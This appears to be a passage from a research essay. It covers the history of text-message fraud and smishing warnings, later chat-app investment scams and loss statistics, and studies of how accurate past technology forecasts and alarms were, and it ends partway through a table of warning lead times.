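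When Americans and Europeans were sending large numbers of texts but had seen little of this fraud, English-language newspapers were reporting that criminals in China were imitating banks by text. A forecaster in London or New York could have used these reports to anticipate similar fraud at home, without deducing it from the design of SMS.

### What operators and researchers expected

Mobile operators probably had a written account of text messages with false senders by 2003 or soon after. *IR.70 SMS SS7 Fraud* (2024), which covers the practice, is the current edition of a document from GSMA, the operators' international trade body. The first version dates from 15 December 2003. The list of later changes mentions new sections on other subjects, which suggests that the part on false senders was there from early on.

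To deliver a text, the sending message centre contacts the recipient's network twice. It first requests the phone's location, and must give its own address to receive the answer. When it then sends the text, a dishonest operator can substitute another company's address. Complaints go to the innocent company, and if the recipient's network blocks the apparent source, it cuts off honest customers while the fraud continues. In the document's example, the text promises a cash prize or a holiday in the Bahamas to anyone who calls an expensive number, and the fraudster keeps the call revenue and disappears.

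This warning reaches step 3 of the four-step scale, the right harm, because GSMA identified both the victims and the method. But many operators already had the problem it described. GSMA also restricted the document until July 2005, so the public could not have used the warning. The document's discussion of forged senders covers phone numbers and network addresses, but not criminals using a bank's name.

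The clearest public prediction came from RedTeam, a group of security testers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. In March 2005 the operator o2 Germany texted customers, asking them to reply with the word "HANDY" (German for mobile phone) if they wanted free settings for picture messages. RedTeam pointed out that a criminal could send the same request from a number that charged up to €4.99 per reply. Customers who got used to answering o2 would be easier to trick. In RedTeam Pentesting's *o2 Germany promotes SMS-Phishing* (2005), the group said it expected phishing by text "to spread even more and become a severe problem". (Phishing means sending a false message that tricks the recipient into giving up money, data or access.)

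RedTeam correctly predicted the harm and the reason for it, but not its scale or date. It also proposed that operators take the cheap precaution of announcing that they would never ask customers to reply to a text, just as banks already said they would never ask for passwords by email. An operator that needed a customer's agreement could text a code for the customer to enter on its website.

The American warning that May was vaguer. *New Threat to Cell Phone Users* (2005), from IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, said that people who went online by phone were as vulnerable to phishing, spam and viruses as computer users. It predicted that unsolicited emails to phone users would rise from under 10 million in 2003 to 500 million in 2005, but this was a forecast of spam, not fraud. It advised installing anti-virus software, patches and spam filters, which would not have protected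 someone who believed a text claiming to be from their bank.

Enck and colleagues published the best-known academic warning in November 2005, but it was mainly about jammed phone networks. Phones receive texts and set up calls over the same radio control channels, each of which can handle about 900 texts an hour. Washington had 120 cell sectors with eight channels each, so 864,000 texts an hour, or 240 a second, would fill them all and block calls. A cable modem was fast enough to send that many because some operators' websites would send one text to ten people at once.

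The phishing warning fills a few paragraphs near the end of the paper, under the heading "The Email of Tomorrow". Enck and colleagues wrote that people should expect spam, phishing and viruses in texts from the internet because email already had all three. They reasoned that people who get comfortable receiving information through a channel will more readily give up sensitive information through it. They saw education as the only practical remedy for phishing, but knew of no operator that told customers it would never ask for such information by text.

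The Register's *DDoS by mobile phone* covered the paper without mentioning phishing. It quoted security experts who doubted that the jamming attack would work, partly because an attacker would struggle to find out which phones were in a particular area. The jamming attack was the paper's most detailed prediction and was supported by a calculation, but so far no city is known to have lost its phone service this way. The paper's short aside about phishing, based on an analogy with email, proved right. A reader in 2005 would have had good reason to think the jamming prediction was more important. Operators may also have taken precautions because of the paper, in which case the jamming warning was not a false alarm.

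### The naming of "smishing", 2006

In June 2006 several security firms reported a text message that claimed the recipient had subscribed to a dating service at $2 a day and gave a web address for cancelling. *Text Messaging Used as Malware Lure* (Naraine, 2006) reports that the site gave visitors step-by-step instructions for clicking past their computer's security warnings. Anyone who followed them installed a program that let criminals control the computer remotely.

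Virus Bulletin's *Phone phishes* (2006) called the technique new, and the security firm McAfee named it "SMiShing". By then Chinese police had been campaigning against text fraud for two years. Only the infected website was new, and the security firms concentrated on it. McAfee expected the attacks to become a substantial threat to companies, according to iTnews' *Cell phone users targeted by 'SMiShing'*. But its researcher David Rayhawk identified a more lasting problem, that a text is more likely than an email to reach a live person.

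Joe Telafici, who ran operations at McAfee's research labs, later listed fraud by text and by automated phone call among future threats and said they would "slowly evolve", according to iTnews' *Sms-ishing &amp; V-ishing amongst future threats*. He gave no date, but he was right about the pace in the United States.

Some experts saw little reason for concern. ITPro's *Phishing moves to SMS* reports that the consulting firm LogicaCMG urged operators to act, while Mike Hijdra, a wireless industry analyst, replied, "I believe this hardly ever happens". He reasoned that operators could see who was sending what, and thought Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between devices, was the bigger danger. His doubts were sensible, since consultants who sell services to operators have a reason to exaggerate, but being able to see fraudulent texts gave operators no incentive to stop them.

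### From texts to chat apps

Fraudsters followed people from text messages to chat apps and reused some of the early stories. Xinhua's *Police warn of mobile phone message frauds* (2005) reported that in July 2005 residents of Guangzhou were getting texts from a stranger who claimed to have had an accident and run out of phone credit. A year later, The Philippine Star's *NTC warns of text scam messages* (2006) reported that the Philippine regulator had warned of texts and calls that claimed a loved one was in hospital and asked for money. In the version that spread on WhatsApp in 2021 and 2022, the sender claims to be the recipient's son or daughter, writing from a new phone, with an urgent bill to pay. British victims reported losing about £1.5 million to it between February and June 2022.

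The table compares three early texts with later frauds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, lists fake bank alerts and "wrong number" messages among the text messages Americans often reported in 2024.

| Early text | What the sender wanted | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| An "old friend" gets back in touch (Taiwan, 2003) | A call to an expensive line | A "wrong number" text that leads to friendship and a fake investment |
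| Someone has spent money from your account (Shanghai, 2005) | A bank transfer "for security" | A fake fraud alert from a bank |
| A stranger has had an accident (Guangzhou, 2005) | Codes from prepaid phone cards | A "son" or "daughter" needs money urgently |

The openings in the first row are similar, but what follows them is very different. The Taiwanese fraud was over in one call. Investment fraud can take weeks or months, and police often call it "pig butchering" because the criminals fatten the victim first. A friendly stranger moves the conversation to a chat app and mentions a profitable investment. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Too good to be true* describes a version in which other members of a chat group post about their profits. The victim puts in some money and receives small returns, which make the scheme look real. After the victim pays in a large sum, the fraudsters disappear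 with the money.

By 2016, fraud rings in Taiwan were already posing as police over messaging apps, calls and texts. Chinese officials put the losses at billions of renminbi a year, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan's Scam Artists Go Global* (2016). In one Chinese province, 62 victims had lost 117 million renminbi, or about $290,000 each. Investigators generally trace the long investment fraud to China in the late 2010s. In January 2021, Interpol warned its 194 member countries about a form that began on dating apps. That September, the FBI reported losses of about $133 million from more than 1,800 complaints in the first seven months of the year. For 2022, it reported losses of $2.57 billion from all cryptocurrency investment fraud.

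WhatsApp had passed two billion users in early 2020, so these warnings came after mass deployment and little more than a year before losses in the billions. The writers of 2003 to 2006 expected quick thefts through an expensive call, a reply or a download, and none described anything like this long fraud. It would have been hard to predict, since it also depended on cryptocurrency, which lets criminals move large sums abroad quickly, and on a great deal of labour. The UN's human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams.

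The move to chat apps also weakened the defences police had built against text scams. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that Taiwan's police were intercepting only about 6% of scams on instant messaging services, and that these scams, unlike text scams, could not be traced to their origins.

### The size of the losses

Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of that. Text was the most common contact method among people who said how the fraudster reached them.

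Scams that started on social media cost people the most. People reported losing $2.1 billion to them in 2025, eight times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. Facebook accounted for the most, with WhatsApp and Instagram a distant second and third. Reported losses to scams that began by text were smaller, at $470 million in 2024, but that was five times the 2020 figure. The number of text scam reports fell over the same period, which suggests that text fraudsters are taking more money from each victim.

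These figures come from voluntary reports, and the FTC does not check each one. Most victims probably never report. The FTC has estimated that fraud in 2024 could have cost as much as $195.9 billion, nearly 16 times the reported total.

The trend is also uncertain. Consumer groups think victims have become more willing to report, which would raise the totals even if fraud stayed the same. The FTC also attributes part of the rise to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, and a few such reports can raise the total a lot. Still, reported losses have risen nearly 430% since 2020, and people's willingness to report would have had to change enormously to explain that.

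The split between channels needs similar care because it records where a fraud started. If a text leads to months of conversation on WhatsApp, the loss counts as a text scam, so the figures probably understate the role of chat apps.

### Registers of sender names

Singapore responded to the OCBC thefts by checking sender names, which SMS had left unverified. It opened a register of names in March 2022, and since 31 January 2023 texts sent under an unregistered name have been labelled "Likely-SCAM". The government reported that scams by SMS fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022.

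That figure probably overstates the register's effect. The OCBC thefts made the last quarter of 2021 unusually bad, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. OCBC and other banks had also stopped putting links in texts to customers. Singapore's total scam losses still rose, from S$660.7 million in 2022 to at least S$1.1 billion in 2024, as criminals relied on chat apps, social media and phone calls. Checking sender names can close only one route, although losses might have been higher if that route had stayed open.

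Britain has a register on which companies can list their sender names, so that networks can block texts that misuse them. Which?, a consumer group, found that scam texts were still getting through, including one in the name of the building society Nationwide. In June 2024 the City of London Police announced arrests over a homemade antenna that had sent thousands of fraudulent texts. Such equipment connects directly to nearby phones, so networks cannot check the sender. Australia chose a compulsory register, with a start date of 1 July 2026.

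Telecoms regulators can regulate texts more easily than chat apps. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked for evidence on messaging scams, its request covered SMS and its successor RCS because both send messages over the mobile network to a phone number, which puts them within Ofcom's telecoms powers. Singapore's compulsory register of SMS sender names began 19 years after the first version of GSMA's document on false senders. By then, much of the fraud had moved to services that such registers don't cover.

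### Meta and scam advertising

Meta owns the three social media services on which Americans report the largest losses to fraud. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on internal documents about how much Meta earned from fraud, in a story reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, or between four and five per daily user. Its safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

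Meta removed an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. By the reasoning used for the spam filters described earlier, that threshold makes sense if removing an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. Both kinds of spam-filter mistake hurt the recipient, but here a wrongful ban costs the advertiser and Meta money, while a missed fraud costs users their savings. Meta therefore has an incentive to set the threshold too high.

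Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more for their advertisements. This would reduce the number of scams users saw, but Meta would earn more from each one that remained. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests that profit was not the purpose.

The documents also show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. According to a November 2024 document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to act.

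Stone said that the documents gave a selective view and that acting only under pressure was not company policy. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could reflect a real improvement, though reports also fall when users stop expecting an answer. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, which are separate from reports about advertisements.

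The December story gives the best evidence of what Meta could have prevented. In 2024 its staff calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

According to one document, staff paused the work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also reported this reply. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's work on advertising fraud, told Lazarus that the company could measure how often each agency's advertisers broke the rules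 and drop the worst agencies.

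## How often are predictions of technology's effects right?

In 2005, Enck and colleagues predicted that text messages could be used to jam a city's phones and to phish. They worked out the jamming attack in detail, but it is not known to have shut down any city's phones. They covered phishing in only a few paragraphs, and it became a worldwide business. Someone who remembers only one of these predictions will think of them as either prophets or alarmists.

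The warnings from Crispin, Denning and Sunstein are easy to find because the harms they described later became familiar. Hardly anybody searches old magazines for predicted harms that never happened, or lists the real harms that nobody predicted. Without counting both, we can learn little from successful warnings about how far to trust the next one.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose people can think of 1,000 possible harms from a new technology and 50 of them will occur, a base rate of 5%. People warn of 40 of those 50, a hit rate of 80%. They also warn of 190 of the 950 harms that will not occur, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

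| | Harm occurs | Harm does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Nobody warned | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 warnings are right. The predictive value, or the chance that a harm somebody has warned of will occur, is therefore about 17%. Writing *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is:

predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

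In the example, the share of warnings that are right is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. The forecasters catch most of the real harms and dismiss most of the imaginary ones, but most of their warnings are still wrong because there are 19 imaginary harms for every real one, and they warn about a fifth of them.

If the forecasters cut their false-alarm rate to 5% and still spotted the same 40 real harms, the predictive value would rise from 17% to about 46%. If they instead spotted all 50 real harms with the same false-alarm rate as before, it would rise only to 21%. A historian who collected only the successful warnings could not tell the 17% case from the 46% case, because both would leave the same 40 documents.

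Warnings are still very informative even if only 17% of them come true. Of the 770 possible harms that nobody warned of, 10 occur, or 1.3%. A harm is therefore more than three times as likely as average if someone warned of it, and about a quarter as likely if nobody did. Searching for old warnings will not find those ten harms. Long investment frauds on chat apps are one such harm, at least in that people writing about text fraud in 2005 did not warn of them.

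The numbers are invented, and in practice the base rate would be the hardest to estimate, because "criminals will use email" could count as one possible harm or as fifty, depending on how finely someone divides it.

### A health service that checked its warnings

Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre predicted which new medical technologies would have a significant impact. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated these predictions like the results of a diagnostic test, comparing each one with expert opinion of the technology's impact three to five years later.

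The centre had picked out 71% of the technologies that went on to have an impact and 27% of those that did not, which is its false-alarm rate. Its predictive value was 14%, meaning that 14% of the technologies it picked out went on to have an impact. When it expected little impact, it was right 98% of the time. The formula gives a base rate of about 6% for these figures, so the invented numbers above are close to the measured ones.

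Simpson and colleagues judged this accuracy acceptable, which seems fair for a screening system meant to show people where to look more closely. The 71% figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 36% to 92%, probably because few of the technologies turned out to matter. Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard. Because the centre existed to help control how new technologies spread, a correct warning could reduce the impact it predicted and then be counted as a mistake.

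The centre was predicting impact rather than harm, only a few years ahead and within one field. Predicting what a new messaging service will do to society is harder.

### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

Under the expected-cost rule, a 5% chance of losing $1 billion justifies spending up to $25 million on a precaution that would prevent half the loss. That limit applies before we know whether anyone has warned of the harm. If someone has, and 17% of such warnings prove correct, the limit rises to about $87 million. If nobody has, it falls to about $6.5 million.

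Suppose a government acts on all 230 warnings in the example, at $10 million each. It spends $2.3 billion and wastes most of it on the 190 false alarms, but it prevents $20 billion in losses, half of the $40 billion that the 40 real harms would have caused. At $100 million per warning, the same policy would cost $23 billion, more than the $20 billion it would save.

The burden of a precaution matters about as much as the quality of the warning. A warning good enough to justify changing the weight of Facebook's angry reaction would not have been good enough to justify holding back email. The burden should also include any harm the precaution does and the trust lost after several false alarms, though lost trust is hard to measure.

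This is also why forecasts can be judged by their usefulness as well as their accuracy. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by an American scientific advisory body, counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. A forecast can therefore succeed even if it is probably wrong, or be right and still fail because nobody can use it.

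### Old predictions of new technology

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a communications scholar at MIT, made an early attempt to study predictions systematically. In 1983 he published a study of 186 predictions about the telephone, made over 65 years. According to Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, Pool found that some people had forecast well and others badly, and that the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together.

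Some of the forecasts that proved wrong were reasonable. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* (2025) describes how people in the late nineteenth century expected the telephone to become a broadcasting medium. A Hungarian service launched in 1893 sent news, concerts and lectures by telephone to more than 6,000 subscribers, but radio later did the same job better.

Pool also remarked that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction". This difficulty makes predictions of social effects hard to grade. Anyone can check whether a predicted technology exists, but grading a prediction that the telephone would spread cities out requires working out how much of the growth of suburbs the telephone caused. Historians may disagree about that for a long time, as psychologists have about the effects of Instagram.

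Book and Frontani repeated Pool's exercise for the internet, collecting 244 predictions published between 1993 and 1995 in newspapers, magazines and one influential book. They did not grade the predictions because most were too vague. Two of the more specific ones were about how many people would be online in 2000. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT predicted one billion, and Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, predicted 300 million. The actual figure was roughly 400 million.

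George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared predictions Americans made over those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. People with general technical knowledge did at most slightly better than others, and specialists in the relevant field did no better. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

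That last result is to be expected, since a predicted effect requires the technology to arrive and the effect to follow. If a technology has a 50% chance of arriving, and the predicted effect has a 60% chance of following once it does, the whole prediction has a 30% chance of being right. The chance is lower still if the effect also depends on how criminals, advertisers or politicians respond, as it did with spam filters and ranked feeds.

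### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to grade the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the judges worked independently, using a five-point scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

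About 45% of the predictions passed. The judges gave some of their best grades to predictions of widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to predictions of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with roughly 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the success in computing to steady growth in capabilities and decline in costs, trends that were already apparent in 1967 and that forecasters could extrapolate. Such trends help predict what computers will be able to do, but they are less useful for predicting harms. Falling costs make it easy to predict that sending a message will become almost free, but not who will take advantage of that.

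Kahn and Wiener were also too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. Their wording allows a milder reading, but even then they expected considerably more than 45%.

Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, wondered whether the judges had been too harsh and graded the list of a hundred forecasts again. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25% were close. The success rate is therefore 49% or 74%, depending on whether near misses count.

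### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter time horizons were more accurate than those with longer ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts that relied on experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

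The distinction between predicting whether something will happen and predicting when fits the forecasts of spam and text fraud fairly well. RedTeam expected phishing by text to become a severe problem but gave no date, while Jupiter could give a figure for commercial email in 2005 because by 2000 there was a trend to extend.

The method is open to some doubt. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, so it commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, who assessed 761 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why the grantmaker learned little from the result.

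The scoring treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, a forecaster wrote that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would consider close. But the forecast was scored as wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. That was five years early on a twelve-year forecast, and the rules allowed an error of only 30%.

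Open Philanthropy was also unconvinced by the comparisons with random guessing in the follow-up and in the study by Fye and colleagues. This matters because the share of correct predictions means little without some idea of how hard they were to make. Forecasters can score 100% by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

### Karnofsky and Luu

Two writers have formed opposite impressions of the track records of well-known futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to people who doubt that anyone can say much about the long-run future, including the future of AI. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their fiction, so they had not been selected for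 accurate predictions.

Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and pulled out every prediction it could find. Graders marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty. Among predictions at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones, Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. On the difficult ones, Clarke got 58%, Asimov 48% and Heinlein 6%. Karnofsky concluded that Asimov looks impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and that as a group they were mediocre but not clueless.

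Arb also marked which predictions were purely about what technology could do, so these can be scored separately from the rest, which were about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| Writer | Right about the technology | Right about its economic or cultural side |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

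All three writers did worse on the second kind, as Wise would have expected, though the numbers for Asimov and Heinlein are small. Together, the three got 61 of 173 predictions right, or 35%.

The software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. By his count, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and Patrick Dixon 10%. Others had made too few checkable predictions to grade. Luu argues that poor predictors apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject and never seriously examine their past mistakes.

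Part of the gap exists because Luu assessed futurists famous for bold predictions, which are less likely to come true. Differences in how ambiguous predictions were scored explain only part of the gap. If Arb's ambiguous predictions counted as failures, Clarke's success rate would drop to 40%, Asimov's to 35% and Heinlein's to 28%, all still far above those of Luu's futurists.

How strictly predictions are graded matters more, as Kurzweil's record shows. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. The predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between true and false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. The assessments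 didn't all cover the same predictions, but a range from 7% to 86% suggests that the graders also used different standards for "correct".

Luu particularly objects to what he calls rounding up. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the rise at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. A grader who rounds up outcomes in the same way will count many predictions as successes, and hindsight bias also pushes graders in that direction.

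Strict grading seems right for judging warnings of harm, since a vague warning is hard to act on even if it comes roughly true. Luu's explanation of why some predictors succeed is less convincing. He thinks the accurate ones, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time, relied on deep knowledge of their subject, whereas Wise found that expertise barely mattered. But Luu chose the good predictors from memory, which he admits may have introduced biases, and he would have been less likely to remember an equally knowledgeable engineer who was wrong.

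Most of this does not undermine Karnofsky's practical conclusion that even predictions of mixed quality are good enough to make a very large possible change worth taking seriously. The same rule applies to acting on a warning, since a 10% chance can justify considerable action when the stakes are high. But it would not justify much confidence in any particular forecast.

### Alarms that look foolish now

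In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans already owned 44 million radios, so her warning came after mass deployment. Many parents today would welcome a child's interest in radio plays.

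*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), which opens with Preston's article, describes a pattern that repeats with each new medium. The public becomes worried, often about children, and politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as new and have no theory to carry over from the last one. Before they can produce a useful result, another technology arrives and the public moves on to it. People had similar fears about novels in the eighteenth century and television in the twentieth.

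Some warnings about consumer technology failed more plainly. In 1878 an assistant postmaster general told a colleague who was leaving to run the telephone company that he was throwing away a good career. In the mid-1990s the engineer Bob Smith predicted that by 2015 violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be "a permanent feature of the cultural landscape". Unlike most writers, Smith gave a date, and it passed without such conflicts. Counting violence by extremists who met online would be the kind of generous reading that makes old texts look prophetic.

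It is less clear that the panics were all false alarms. Orben says that concern about radio has practically disappeared, but that does not show that radio was harmless. The psychological study *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to think that it corrupts the young. If so, fear of a technology will fade in a generation whether or not it was justified.

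The paper *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites portable cameras as an early case of a "privacy panic cycle", in which people first see a technology as a threat and later accept it as normal. But people did lose some privacy to cameras and then got used to the loss, so the Victorians who objected to strangers photographing them were partly right.

People who oppose regulation often cite past panics about technology. After Frances Haugen's disclosures, the American Action Forum's *Lessons from Past Technopanics for Current Social Media Debates* used this history to argue that Congress should be wary of acting on social media. It describes a cycle in which new products reveal unintended consequences, which society then overcomes through learning, new norms and policy. By this account, the harms were real and policy helped to overcome them. A more basic problem is that a list of alarms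 that turned out to be silly doesn't show how many were justified, and someone could write an equally long list of those, beginning with lead in petrol.

### The European search for false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, which advises the EU, published its first volume on early warnings. It dealt only with warnings that governments had ignored, with harmful results. The editors had invited industry to suggest cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. The agency made a greater effort to find such cases for a later volume.

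In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged false positives, cases where regulators were said to have acted against a risk that did not exist. They found 88, most of them from a handful of books that criticise excessive regulation. They then checked each one against scientific reviews, using the method set out in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

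About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which had damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. The evidence was still unsettled for another third, including brain tumours from mobile phones, on which later research has been mostly reassuring. In most of the rest, the alarm never led to regulation, the critic had looked at only one of several risks, or reducing one risk would have increased another. Four were genuine false alarms, which led to a 1976 American vaccination programme against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return.

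Swine flu is the most instructive false alarm, because the decision behind it was sensible. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a strain resembling the flu of 1918. As far as anyone knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford put $135 million into vaccine for the whole population. About 40 million people received it, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

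The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people and cost $3.9 billion. On money alone, spending $135 million on vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a similar pandemic, multiplied by the share of the loss that vaccination would prevent, was above about 3.5%. If the vaccine prevented half the loss, a 7% chance would have been enough, and officials had reason to think the chance was much higher. It is fairer to blame them for rejecting one adviser's cheaper suggestion, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing it at that point would take too long.

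Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with harms that regulators failed to prevent. They show convincingly that most of the critics' examples do not hold up, but their broader conclusion does not follow. Four of the 88 alleged false alarms met their definition, but a false-alarm rate would have to be calculated out of all the harms that never happened, and nobody has counted those.

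The definition also leaves out many false alarms. It counts a case only if regulators acted and scientists were confident that the risk was absent. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism fails the first condition, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. In ordinary language it is one of the clearest false alarms of recent decades, and a harmful one. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime. The fear of radio addiction would not count either, nor would most panics about consumer technology, because governments seldom regulated the product.

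### How the selection of cases drives the answer

Collections of past warnings about technology can mislead readers about how often such warnings are right, because the cases were chosen after the outcomes were known. Accounts of panics cover fears that later generations laugh at, so someone who reads only these will conclude that warnings are nearly always wrong. The European agency's first volume covers warnings that had come true, and its later review of false alarms used a test under which few alarms could count as false. Someone who reads only those volumes will conclude that warnings are nearly always right. A history of spam that starts with spam and works backwards also selects its case by the outcome.

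The remedy is to choose the sample before grading any predictions. For example, a researcher could grade every warning of harm from home computers that a set of newspapers printed in 1985, and separately list the harms that did occur to see which ones nobody had mentioned. Book and Frontani came close to this for the internet by searching for words such as "predict" and "forecast" and keeping what they found, but most of those predictions were too vague to grade.

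Even a fair sample would undercount good warnings. John Vanston, a technology forecaster, points out that the best forecasts often fail to come true because somebody acted on them. For each warning that didn't come true, graders would have to find out whether anyone had acted on it, and often they couldn't, as with Enck's jamming attack.

Nobody seems to have graded past predictions of consumer technology's harms. The closest available figure is the 35% accuracy of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein's predictions about technology's economic and cultural effects. That figure covers only three writers, includes predicted benefits as well as harms, and excludes every prediction too ambiguous to grade. Warnings of specific harms may be right more or less often, but a rate well below half would be consistent with every study that graded strictly.

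## How much time did the warnings give, and why was so little done with it?

The table covers six harms from the earlier sections. Each row starts with the earliest known warning at step 3 of the four-step scale, meaning its author said who would suffer and how. The last two columns give the lead times from that warning to mass deployment and to mass harm.

| Harm | First warning to name it | Mass deployment | Mass harm | First effective response | Warning to deployment | Warning to mass harm |
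|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | May 1978: Crispin on junk mail | 2000: half of American adults online | May 2003: spam outnumbers other email | About 2006: filters spare many users most of it | 22 years | 25 years |
| Filter bubbles | December 1996: Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson | 2011: 36% of Americans under 30 get news from social networks | Not established | None | 14 years | Not applicable |
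| Recommended extremist groups | 2016: Lee's presentation | By April 2016: nearly 2 billion monthly Facebook users | 2016: extremist content in over a third of large German political groups | January 2021 at the earliest: Facebook says it will stop recommending political groups | None | None |
| Violence in Myanmar | Spring 2014: Benesch at Facebook | By 2018: about 18 million Facebook users | August 2017: army campaign against the Rohingya | 2018: about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers, effect unmeasured | Under 4 years | 3 years |
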